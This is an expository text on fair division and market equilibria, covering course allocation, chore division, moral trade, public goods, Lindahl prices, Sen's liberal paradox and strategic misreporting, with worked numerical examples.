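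Even an approximate equilibrium may be hard to find. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos that the problem stays hard when people's purchases are only approximately their best and the market clears only approximately. The proof also covers equal budgets, but it depends on an unproven conjecture about PPAD. All these results concern the worst case, and a particular group's preferences may be much easier to handle.

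### Goods that people cannot cut

As the previous section explained, no equilibrium exists when two people with equal budgets trade over a single indivisible good. Babaioff and colleagues show that for two people with additive values, an equilibrium with exactly equal budgets exists if some allocation gives each person at least half of the total value, as that person values the items. If no allocation does, the two people can still reach an equilibrium by making their budgets slightly unequal, however many items there are.

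Unequal budgets also matter less when each person can get several items. In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Budish (2008) describes two people dividing a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock, with at most two items each. If one person chose all their items before the other, as in the method that works for houses, they would take both diamonds. Suppose instead that their budgets are 1.01 and 1, and that the big diamond costs 1.005, the small one 0.6, the pretty rock 0.4 and the ugly rock nothing. The extra 0.01 lets the richer person buy the big diamond, along with the ugly rock, but the other person still has enough to buy the small diamond and the pretty rock.

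Babaioff and colleagues found that slightly unequal budgets can fail for two people and five items when a bundle's value isn't the sum of its items' values, for example because one item is useful only together with another. Their paper leaves open whether nearly equal budgets are enough for more than two people with additive values. They cite a later counterexample with four people, but it uses budgets that may be far from equal.

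Budish (2011), the published version of the paper with the diamonds, handles any number of people and any preferences by also relaxing the requirement that everything sells exactly once. Its main application is assigning business school students to courses. Each student's budget lies between 1 and 1 + β, where β can be as small as the school likes but not zero. Each student gets the best schedule they can afford, and some courses may have a few students too many or too few.

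To measure the error, we take the number of seats by which each course misses its capacity, square these numbers, add them up and take the square root. Empty seats in a course that costs nothing don't count. Budish proved that there are always prices for which this error is at most √(*kM*/2), where *k* is the largest number of courses a student may take and *M* is the number of courses. At Harvard Business School, *k* was 5 and *M* was 50 in a single semester, so the bound was about 11. That allows an error of 11 seats in one course, or 3 seats in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats. Because the bound doesn't depend on the number of students, it matters less as the school grows.

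Seats can't be divided, so Budish replaces the equal-split guarantee with one based on what he calls the maximin share. A student imagines sorting the seats into as many bundles as there are students, knowing that the others will choose first and leave her the worst one. The best bundle she can secure is her maximin share. When the budgets are close enough, each student gets at least what her maximin share would be if there were one more student. She may still envy another student, but removing a single course from that student's schedule would end her envy.

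The proof shows that suitable prices exist without showing how to find them. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proved in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) that finding them is as hard as any problem in PPAD when the budgets are very close together. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) extends this to budgets that differ by some fixed proportion. Othman and colleagues also showed that it is even harder to tell whether a school has an exact equilibrium or whether its smallest possible error is about as large as Budish allows. However, these results concern the hardest cases. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) presents an algorithm that clears real course markets with no error, and a variant of it is in commercial use.

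Another approach, in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), makes incomes random and requires prices to balance supply with expected demand. If one house is priced at 2, Ann and Ben might each have a 50% chance of receiving an income of 2 and otherwise receive nothing. On average they demand one house. If their incomes were drawn independently, they could both end up able to afford it, so the group has to link the draws and give exactly one of them the money. This is the same as tossing a coin for the house, but when there are more goods, people can still spend their random incomes on what they value most.

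### Chores

Resources can come with burdens, such as debts, polluted land or work that someone has to do. The same definition of equilibrium works here if we treat prices as wages. Everyone must earn 1, people choose the least unpleasant way to do so, and wages are set so that every chore gets done exactly once. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in this case too, and that it is still efficient, envy-free and no worse for anyone than an equal split of the chores. But there may be several equilibria, and people can fare very differently from one to another.

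An example from their 2017 paper has three chores, here called cooking, cleaning and laundry. Ann minds them at 1, 3 and 1, and Ben minds them at 2, 1 and 1. An equal split would be a burden of 2.5 for Ann and 2 for Ben. There are four equilibria:

| Ann does | Ben does | Wages for cooking, cleaning, laundry | Burden on Ann | Burden on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | cleaning, laundry | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
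| cooking, half the laundry | cleaning, half the laundry | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| cooking, laundry | cleaning | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| cooking, laundry, a sixth of the cleaning | the rest of the cleaning | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.83 |

At the top of the table, Ann gets the whole gain over the equal split, and at the bottom Ben does. Ann and Ben still have to haggle over how to divide the gain, because they have to agree on which prices to use.

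With goods, a higher price makes people buy less, which brings demand back down to supply. A higher wage for cooking makes cooking more attractive, but it also lets Ann earn the 1 she needs with less work. If cooking pays 1, she can stop after cooking, but if it pays 0.5, she has to do the laundry as well. Each set of wages is therefore consistent with its own division of the work.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain that the group can't avoid the problem by dividing exemptions from chores, which are goods, because nobody can be exempt from more than the whole of a chore. The ordinary market for goods sets no such limit on what each person may buy. The Eisenberg–Gale program doesn't carry over to chores either. An equilibrium for chores can be any point on the efficient frontier where the product of the burdens is stationary, including a local minimum.

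For two people and *m* chores, there can be up to 2*m* − 1 equilibria with different burdens. In larger groups the number can grow exponentially, and one example with six people and five chores has 31. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the efficient division with the highest product of burdens. In the table, this is the equal division, with a product of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This rule nearly always gives a single answer, but they offer no specific moral argument for it.

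When at least four people divide at least two chores, any efficient and envy-free rule that picks a single outcome can be abrupt, in that a tiny change in how much someone dislikes a chore can cause a jump in who does what.

Less work can also leave someone with a heavier burden. Suppose doing all the ironing is a burden of 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben, while doing all the digging is a burden of 4 for Ann and 1 for Ben. Ann irons and Ben digs, so each has a burden of 1. They then get a machine that does eight ninths of the ironing. An equal split of the remaining work would give Ben a burden of 0.72, so the equal-split guarantee lets him refuse to do more than 72% of the digging. Ann has to do the other 28%, which is a burden of 1.11 even without any ironing, so she is worse off than before the machine. Bogomolnaia and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no efficient rule that picks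 one outcome can both keep the equal-split guarantee for chores and ensure that less work never harms anyone.

When a group divides goods and chores together, the result depends on whether the goods outweigh the chores. Suppose we replace the laundry with something that Ann and Ben both like. If each values it at 3 or 4, both can end up better off than with nothing to divide, and the equilibrium is unique. If each values it at 2, both break even. If each values it at 1, both end up worse off, and there may again be several equilibria. An equilibrium never leaves one of them better off and the other worse off than with nothing to divide.

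Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that computing an exact equilibrium for chores with additive burdens is among the hardest problems in CLS, a class inside PPAD. They started from a problem already known to be that hard, finding a point where no small step improves a quadratic function. From the function they constructed a chore market, so that anyone who could find the market's equilibrium could also find such a point. A fast method for all problems in CLS would undermine several assumptions behind modern cryptography, so there probably isn't one. For goods with additive values, by contrast, fast exact methods have been known for years.

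The theorem covers markets in which some people must earn more than others. Equal division, where everyone must earn the same, is a special case that could be easier. The problem is also manageable if the number of people or the number of chores is fixed. For larger cases, some methods find an approximate equilibrium in reasonable time. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) reviews some of them and notes that earlier ones had to solve a difficult optimization problem at every step.

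*Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* (2022) proves that even a close approximation to an equilibrium is hard to find if people start with different bundles of chores. Equal division avoids that difficulty because everyone starts with the same bundle. But an algorithm that finds one equilibrium for Ann and Ben's housework might return any row of the table, and they would still have to decide whether to accept it.

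## Bargains about what others do with their shares

The prices described so far are for things, such as a unit of X or Y, and they work well as long as people care only about their own shares. But suppose Ann and Ben each own half of a wooded valley, and Ann wants the trees on Ben's half to stay. Felling them is worth 3 to Ben, in money, and keeping them is worth 5 to Ann. Ben will fell the trees even if the land market clears perfectly, because nobody has offered him anything to leave them alone. The efficiency proof assumed that people could buy whatever they wanted at the going prices, but there was no market in which Ann could pay Ben to keep his trees.

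If Ben's farm is worth 20 to him and Ann has no use for it, she does better to pay him for a promise than to buy the land. Buying it would cost her at least 20, and the trees are worth only 5 to her. Any payment between 3 and 5 for the promise leaves both of them better off, and Ben keeps his farm. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) describes a deal of this kind from 1987. Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed.

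The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1969 that one can treat every such effect as a good with its own price. There would then be a price for Ben's trees as Ann sees them, and the efficiency proof would work again. But that market would have only one buyer and one seller, so no competition would push the payment toward any particular figure between 3 and 5, and Ann and Ben would have to haggle. With 10,000 owners, there would also be almost 100 million markets, one for each pairing of a person with someone else's share.

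### Moral trade

Some people have moral reasons for wanting to influence what others do, and they can trade for that influence. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in the meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and that either can end the arrangement at any time.

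Paul wouldn't give up meat for the animals' sake, but he is glad to do it if that sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to charities for the poor and wouldn't give 1% of her income just to help them. By trading, she roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents. Each concedes something that matters more to the other, as Ann did when she gave Ben her half of Y.

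People can also trade when they disagree completely about an issue, if they agree about something else. Ord describes two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000 to a campaign on gun control, one for it and one against. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their donations cancel out, so they can agree to send it there. This can work even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as well. Each then sees the two donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side, so the deal is worth making if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

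Sometimes no single plan is better for both people than working separately. Suppose Ann and Ben each work on their own cause, and each values the result at 6. If they both worked on Ann's cause, she would value the result at 10 and he would value it at 4. If they both worked on Ben's, the figures would be reversed. Neither will join the other outright, but if they toss a coin to choose the cause, each can expect a value of 7. Any lottery that gives Ann's cause between a one-third and a two-thirds chance is at least as good for both as working separately. Ord also suggests taking turns, if the situation repeats, or a side payment, in which Ann gives some of her charity budget to a cause that Ben chooses.

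These deals are mostly like ordinary trades, but Pelc points out a difference. Ann benefits from Ben's different tastes when she trades Y for X, whereas Victoria would have been better off if Paul had agreed with her about animals from the start. People who make moral trades therefore recover part of what they lose by disagreeing. Pelc adds that polarization makes moral trade harder, because people who disagree about one issue then tend to disagree about the others too, and have fewer unrelated concessions to offer.

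Moral trade also requires more trust than buying apples, which the buyer can inspect. Victoria can't see what Paul eats when she isn't there. Ord suggests that people could put money in escrow and lose it if they break the deal. It is harder to know what someone would have done without a deal. Paul might have become a vegetarian anyway, and Ben might never have meant to fell his trees. Worse, someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

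In two surveys of 4,300 Americans, Pelc found that large majorities were open to moral trades, even over abortion. People with strong views were less willing. Their most common practical concern was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as something to sell. Pelc's respondents did not have to carry out any trades, and real attempts have been rare. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge offered to cancel out opposing donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades. Ord thinks this was probably because of unresolved legal questions about political donations.

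### Which values gain from trade

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much groups with different moral views could gain by trading the resources of space. They expect large gains when the groups want different things. One group might want planets it can live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions. One might care most about our own solar system, while another doesn't mind where its resources are. Groups can also differ in how long they are willing to wait, or in how they feel about risks such as finding that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

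Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 stars, 10 of them nearby. Ann cares only about the nearby stars, while Ben values all stars equally. Under an equal split, each gets 5 nearby stars and 45 distant ones. Ann then trades all her distant stars for Ben's nearby ones. She now has all 10 nearby stars, up from 5, and he has 90 stars, up from 50.

If Ben divides the stars with Cal instead, and Cal also values them all equally but has a different use for them, no exchange of stars can help both. Ben's and Cal's values are linear in resources: another star is worth as much to them when they have a million as when they have one. Two people with linear values can gain by trading stars if they prefer different ones. Otherwise, they need to find a use for the stars that serves both their values if both are to gain.

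Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of one group that cares about bliss and another that cares about wisdom. The two groups might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group thinks this society is 80% as good as the one it would have built alone. If Ben and Cal have these values and build the shared society on all 100 stars, each gets the equivalent of 80 stars instead of 50. If they thought it only 40% as good, they would do better to build separately, each on his own 50 stars.

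Even a perfect compromise can only double what two such groups get from an equal split. Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill (2026) note in *Moral public goods are a big deal* that a hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for 100 different views at once, and they doubt that one usually exists. The more precisely each view specifies the best use of resources, the less likely a compromise is to be good by the standards of both.

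Views that seem similar can be especially hard to reconcile. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both think worship matters most but who worship different gods, so no act of worship satisfies both. Each could probably gain more by trading with someone who cares mainly about the environment.

How well someone with linear values does therefore depends on how many others compete for the same resources. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) models many easygoing people, who care mostly about the Milky Way, and a few people with linear values, who also want distant galaxies. If 9,998 of 10,000 owners are easygoing and spend their equal budgets nearby, the distant galaxies stay cheap and the other two owners can each buy about half of them, around 5,000 times what an equal split would have given them. If all 10,000 had linear and incompatible values, each would still have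 a ten-thousandth after trading.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think linear values may become more common as people get richer. Someone who already has a house, food and good health may spend additional wealth on things they can never have enough of, such as helping others or owning more galaxies. If so, people may find it easier to agree on a division while they still care about things that modest wealth can buy. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts easier to enforce and good deals easier to find, but they warn that threats could cancel the gains.

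### Public goods and the incentive to stay out

Ann and Ben could settle the matter of the trees between themselves. It is harder when thousands of people want the same thing.

Suppose there are 10,000 people, and each unit that anyone spends on some project is worth 0.001 to each of them. One unit then produces 10 units of total benefit, but the person who spends it gets back only 0.001. The table shows how much one person gains or loses by spending a unit on the project or keeping it, compared with nobody spending anything on it.

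| What the others do | Pay one unit | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else pays | −0.999 | 0 |
| 1,000 others pay | 0.001 | 1 |
| All 9,999 others pay | 9 | 9.999 |

If everyone contributes, each person gains 9. But in every row, a person gains 0.999 more by keeping their unit, so a group of people who care only about their own gain will fund nothing. Economists call it free-riding when someone keeps their unit while others contribute. Equal division doesn't prevent free-riding, because each owner faces the same choice whatever the size of their share. Nobody loses anything, so the equal-split guarantee holds, but the outcome is far from efficient.

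An obvious remedy is a conditional contract, or assurance contract, under which people contribute only if enough others do. If it requires all 10,000 signatures, nobody can free-ride, because anyone who refuses gives up a gain of 9. Signing also carries no risk. But a single refusal cancels the deal. Even if each person is 99.9% likely to sign, independently of the others, all 10,000 will sign only about once in 22,000 attempts.

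A contract that takes effect with 9,000 signatures is less fragile, but it makes free-riding possible again. Davidson and colleagues analyse contracts like this one, assuming for simplicity that any payments beyond the required number are wasted. If exactly 8,999 others sign, one more signature saves the deal and the signer gains 8. If at least 9,000 others sign, the deal goes ahead anyway and the signer loses 1. Signing is therefore worthwhile only if the first case is at least an eighth as likely as the second, which is unlikely in a large group.

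People might also sign at random, with the probability that makes everyone indifferent between signing and staying out. For 1,000 people who each value a unit of shared spending at 0.01, Davidson and colleagues calculate that a contract with a 90% threshold would succeed about a third of the time. In the example with 10,000 people, the gain per person is the same, but the calculated chance of success is less than one in a thousand. Contracts are much more likely to succeed when each signer stands to gain more. With 100 million people and a value of 0.001, the probability of success is 99%, because each signer stands to gain about 90,000 times what they pay.

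One can pay signers a small sum if the contract fails, but this does little to persuade someone to sign if they hope it will succeed without them. Davidson and colleagues also cite a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that some kinds of voluntary one-round schemes cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Schemes with several rounds might work better, but Davidson and colleagues have studied these less.

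They see a deeper problem if people can change their own preferences. Someone who expects an offer to share the cost of a project could stop caring about the project beforehand. The organizer would then have no reason to include that person in the deal, and the others would fund what that person used to want. If everyone does this, nobody is left to fund the project.

### Personal prices

People who are willing to pay for a public good still have to agree on how much of it to provide. Ann and Ben, for example, have to agree on the height of their flood barrier. In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging people different prices for the same good, chosen so that they all want the same amount of it and their payments cover its cost.

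Suppose the barrier costs 6 per metre. When it is *h* metres high, Ann would pay 8 − 2*h* per metre to raise it a little further, and Ben would pay 4 − *h*. If they split the cost equally, at 3 per metre each, Ann wants 2.5 metres and Ben wants 1. If Ann pays 4 per metre and Ben pays 2, both want 2 metres. This height is also efficient, because the last bit of barrier is worth 6 per metre to them together, which is what it costs.

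| Arrangement | Height | Ann pays | Ben pays | Ann's net gain | Ben's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann builds alone | 1 m | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Lindahl prices | 2 m | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In theory, Lindahl prices also solve the problem of the 10,000 people. Each person's price for a unit of shared spending is 0.0001, and each person values that unit at 0.001, so everyone wants as much shared spending as the group can afford.

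Duncan Foley, who proposed the test of envy-freeness, proved in 1970 that Lindahl prices exist under conditions much like those for ordinary markets. He also proved that, at these prices, no group can do better for all its members by leaving and providing public goods with its own resources. So if everyone starts with an equal share, no one ends up worse off than they would be alone with that share.

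But it assumes that people who leave get nothing from public goods that others provide. In the table, Ben gains 2 at Lindahl prices compared with having no barrier. Without a deal, however, Ann would build 1 metre on her own, and Ben would gain 3.5 for free. Lindahl prices therefore leave him worse off than the equal split with no trade, which breaks the equal-split guarantee. Other ways of sharing the cost avoid this problem. If Ben paid 2 toward the 2-metre barrier and Ann paid 10, he would gain 4 and she would gain 2, so both would do better than if she built alone.

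People can also envy each other again, because they no longer face the same prices. Ann pays twice as much as Ben for the same barrier and would rather have his bill. Ben has a reason to pretend he doesn't want a barrier. If Ann believes him, she will build 1 metre at her own expense. With Lindahl prices, each person's claims determine what that person pays, whereas in a market with thousands of buyers, one person's lie about how much they want bread hardly moves the price.

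### Public goods that people want for moral reasons

People may want to end poverty or protect a forest even if they never benefit from it themselves. Milton Friedman noted in 1962 that he benefited from the relief of poverty no matter who paid for it, and that people might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano gave such cases that name and used them to defend redistribution.

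Christiano imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. Money matters less to people the more they have, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But a noble cares a million times as much about himself as about any one peasant, so giving a peasant a coin is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. If all thousand nobles give a coin each, the combined gift is worth ten times as much to each noble as the coin he gave up.

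None of the nobles would give anything alone, but all of them would vote for a tax. If the peasants shared the proceeds equally, each noble would most prefer a 45% tax on nobles' incomes, and would prefer any rate below 90% to no tax at all. At 45%, the peasants' incomes would rise to 5.5 times what they were. Christiano concludes that, contrary to what some libertarians claim, donations can't simply replace taxes in helping the poor, because people who would gladly pay as part of a common effort may have no reason to pay alone.

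Readers of the essay questioned whether real people are like the nobles. One objected that the nobles in the example are all just charitable enough to support redistribution but not to give anything themselves, whereas real people's altruism may vary a great deal. Another thought that countries would coordinate more on foreign aid than they do if people saw ending poverty as a public good, and that donors mostly want to be good people, or at least to look like them. This reader later admitted overlooking the World Bank and the international target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

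Davidson and colleagues apply the idea to a distant future in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilizations. They value their own copies a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good, and don't care about anyone else's copies. Without a bargain, they all make copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of their own copies. They value each of those galaxies a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

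With linear values, two people gain at most twofold from a compromise, but here the gain grows with the number of people. However, if each person values a unit of the shared good at *m* times a unit spent on themselves, the group needs more than 1/*m* members to gain from contributing. In the earlier example, *m* was 0.001, so a group of 1,000 would neither gain nor lose.

In a second example from Davidson and colleagues, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. They want basic goods, copies of themselves and the shared good. Each extra unit of basic goods matters less to them, but they value the other two linearly. The table shows how they spend the money.

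| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | nearly all | 0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone gets only one five-billionth as much value from a dollar spent on the shared good as from a dollar spent on copies. When everyone coordinates, each dollar a person gives brings in $10 billion altogether, so it is worth twice as much to that person as a dollar spent on copies. The shared good is then also a better use of money than some of the basic goods, so people cut their spending on basic goods from $400 to $100.

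Equal division with purely voluntary trade may never get beyond the second row, because people are still tempted to free-ride. Davidson and colleagues therefore favour spreading power widely but keeping a government that can tax people to pay for shared goods they vote for. This gives up part of what equal division promises, because someone who doesn't value the shared good can refuse a trade but not a tax, and may end up worse off than if they had just kept an equal share.

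Davidson and colleagues also discuss a way to avoid free-riding without a government. If people treat their own choice as evidence of what many similar people elsewhere will choose, they can't expect to keep their money while the others pay. This works only for people who accept that way of making decisions and think enough others reason as they do.

The case for coordination is weaker for some kinds of preferences. People today rarely give a much larger fraction of their income to charity when they learn that it does more good than they thought. If they always give the same fraction, matching contributions from billions of others won't change how much they spend. In other cases, people may coordinate with a smaller group instead. Suppose a nation has 1 billion of the world's 10 billion people, and its members value a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as something that everyone values.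 They would gain ten times as much from a deal among themselves as from one with everybody.

People might also agree to fund something bad. Davidson and colleagues give the example of punishing wrongdoers excessively, which they think would be worse than spending the money on personal consumption. They expect good agreements to outweigh bad ones, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

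### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed that letting people decide about their own affairs can conflict with efficiency when they care about one another's private choices.

His example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then notorious for its sex scenes, and two people usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads the book. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

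| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

If people may decide what they themselves read, then nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it, because Prude would rather not, and Lewd reading it is better still, because Lewd would like to. So Lewd should read the book. Yet both of them would prefer that Prude read it instead. Whichever of the three outcomes society chooses, it either overrides someone's choice about his own reading or passes up an outcome that both prefer.

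Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always avoid such a circle if it works for every possible set of preferences, ranks one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it, and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

A common reply is that Prude and Lewd can sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Both are then better off than if Lewd had read it, and both have used their rights, much as Ben did when he accepted money to leave his trees standing. The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that people can waive a right when insisting on it would leave them worse off. On this view, the right to choose what you read includes the freedom to trade that choice away, and the conflict disappears once people can make binding agreements.

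Sen was not convinced, because once they have signed, Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd has good reason to read it in secret. To enforce the contract, someone would have to check that Prude is really reading and not just turning the pages, and monitor what Lewd reads at home. This would intrude on the private choices that the right was meant to protect.

Sen also questioned whether they would sign. Lewd may like the idea of Prude reading the book and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business, and Prude may think the same about what Lewd reads. Wanting an outcome does not commit a person to bargaining for it, particularly if they believe that others should make such choices for themselves. Equal division with trade lets them decline, but then Lewd reads the book, though both would have preferred that Prude read it.

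## Finding out what people want, and experience with real markets

The auctioneer who sets prices for Ann and Ben has to rely on what they tell her about their values. With only two people, one of them may get better terms by lying.

Ben values X at 6 and Y at 4, and if he says so, he gains nothing from trade. Suppose he claims 7.5 and 2.5 instead. He then appears willing to buy X until it costs three times as much as Y, so the auctioneer sets prices of 1.5 and 0.5. Ann's budget now buys 2/3 of X instead of 5/6, and the value of her share falls from 6.67 to 5.33. Ben gets the rest of X and all of Y, which are worth 2 + 4 = 6 by his true values.

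Ben's best claim is just short of Ann's figures of 8 and 2. It gives him a total of 6.25, which includes the whole gain from trade. But he has to know roughly what Ann wants. If he overshoots and claims 8.5 and 1.5, he will look like the one who cares more about X. He will get 5/8 of X and no Y, which is worth only 3.75 to him, and Ann will get the rest, worth 5 to her. Ben would have done better with the equal split and no trade. The equal-split guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the preferences people report.

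Ann can't get the gain back by lying too. As long as she claims to want X, relative to Y, more strongly than Ben does, his claims alone determine the price.

### Why lying pays less in a large group

Suppose more people join, half of them with Ann's values and half with Ben's, and the stock of goods grows in proportion. If everyone is honest, each person with Ben's values still gets 5. The table shows what Ben gets if he is the only one who lies.

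| Size of group | Ben claims 7.5 and 2.5 | Ben makes his best claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.07 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5 (the truth) |
| 10 or more | 5 | 5 (the truth) |

In the group of four, Ben's lie still raises the price of X, but the other person with his values buys all the Y, so Ben has to spend his whole budget on X at the higher price. In a group of ten or more, his lie doesn't change the prices.

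If everyone with Ben's values makes the same false claim, each of them gets 6, however large the group is. But such a conspiracy is hard to maintain, because in a large group a single member who told the truth could spend everything on Y at 0.5 a unit and get 8.

In *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019), Azevedo and Budish turn this into a general test. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if honesty is always a person's best choice, whatever the others report. The market with equal budgets isn't strategy-proof, as Ben's lie shows. Azevedo and Budish require only that in a large enough group, nobody can expect to gain more than a tiny amount by lying, given what they might reasonably believe about the others. The test uses expected gains because even among a thousand buyers, an unusual combination of reports can let one person change the price noticeably, but people can rarely tell when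 they are in that position.

In a large market, freedom from envy removes the incentive to lie about preferences. Ben can't move the prices, so a lie can only get him what is received by people who honestly report the preferences he pretends to have. If he doesn't envy them, he gains nothing by lying.

However, having many participants is not enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. People also need to face prices that their own reports barely affect. If the winners of an auction each pay what they bid, someone who values a painting at 10 does better to bid 6 than 10 whenever 6 is likely to win, no matter how many people take part.

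For divisible goods and additive values, as in Ann and Ben's market, *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* proves that the expected gain from lying shrinks toward zero as the group grows, if people's values are drawn at random and the supply grows with the group. The paper also shows that the incentive to lie can return if the group tries to give men and women the same mix of goods by adjusting their reported values until both sexes appear to want the same things. Some people then get goods they don't want and could do better by misreporting, even in a huge group. The group can avoid this by aiming for equal average utility instead, and giving larger budgets to whichever sex would otherwise be worse off.

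Large numbers of participants don't help with bargains that only two people can make, like the one over Ben's trees. Felling them is worth 3 to Ben and keeping them is worth 5 to Ann, but suppose Ben thinks her value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If he can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, his best price is 6.5. He estimates a 35% chance that Ann will accept it, although there is a 70% chance that some deal would benefit them both. Because 6.5 is more than keeping the trees is worth to Ann, she refuses and Ben fells them.

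Better procedures can recover only part of the loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and neither can be sure that a deal is worth making, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites this result.

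Under a random dictator rule, no one gains by misreporting their preferences, because the person drawn gets what they ask for. Few other rules have this property. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people rank a list of outcomes and can never gain by misreporting, the rule must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one person's ranking or choose between only two outcomes.

### Assigning people to positions

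In *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979), the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser adapted the market with equal budgets to things like jobs or rooms, where each person gets exactly one. People say how much they value each position and spend their budgets on chances of getting each one. Each person's chances must add up to 100%. A lottery then fills every position and gives everyone the chances they bought.

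Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have to fill one post in the capital, one on the coast and one in the desert. They all rank the posts in that order. Ann and Ben value them at 10, 2 and 0, while Cal values them at 10, 8 and 0. If they choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of each post, which is worth 4 to Ann, 4 to Ben and 6 to Cal.

Suppose each of them now has a budget of 1, and the capital costs 2, the coast 1 and the desert 0. Ann and Ben each buy a 50% chance of the capital and take the desert otherwise, while Cal buys the coast for certain. Ann and Ben can each expect 5, and Cal gets 8. All three are better off, although either Ann or Ben will still end up in the desert and envy the others.

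This gain can't be seen from rankings, because all three people rank the posts the same way. The scheme works only if they also report how strong their preferences are. Economists have mainly used it as a model for other designs, including those that business schools use to assign courses.

### Courses at Wharton

The Wharton School, a business school in Philadelphia, has about 1,700 students and offers up to 350 courses each semester. Students used to bid points for places in courses. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) notes that such systems require students to think strategically and often produce inefficient results. A student who bids too little for a popular course misses it, and one who bids too much has too few points left for other courses.

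Wharton replaced the bidding with a system based on Budish's approximate market, in which students have slightly unequal budgets. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system. Students rate the courses, and can say that two courses are worth more or less together than separately. A computer then tries different prices, finds the best schedule each student could afford, and adjusts the prices to bring demand closer to the number of seats. This requires solving billions of small optimization problems.

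Budish's theorem allows a few courses to have slightly too many students, but Wharton needed every class to fit its room. The program therefore raises the prices of overfull courses until no course has more students than seats. It then lets students spend a little more than their original budgets to fill seats that are still empty.

After two semesters of full use, Budish and colleagues judged the assignments both fair and efficient. In surveys, students were much more satisfied with Course Match than with the old auction and thought it much fairer. The surveys compared only these two systems, so they provide little evidence of how Course Match would perform against other alternatives. Several other business schools have also switched from bidding to this kind of market.

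The computer's schedules can only be as good as the students' ratings. Before Wharton adopted the system, Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested it against the old auction in a laboratory experiment with Wharton students. To check the ratings, they also asked students to choose directly between pairs of schedules, which showed whether a student preferred someone else's schedule and whether the ratings predicted the choices.

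The new system reduced envy, so the students' reports were accurate enough for it to improve on the auction. But mistakes in the reports did real harm. Students found it harder to say how much they preferred one course to another than to say which they preferred.

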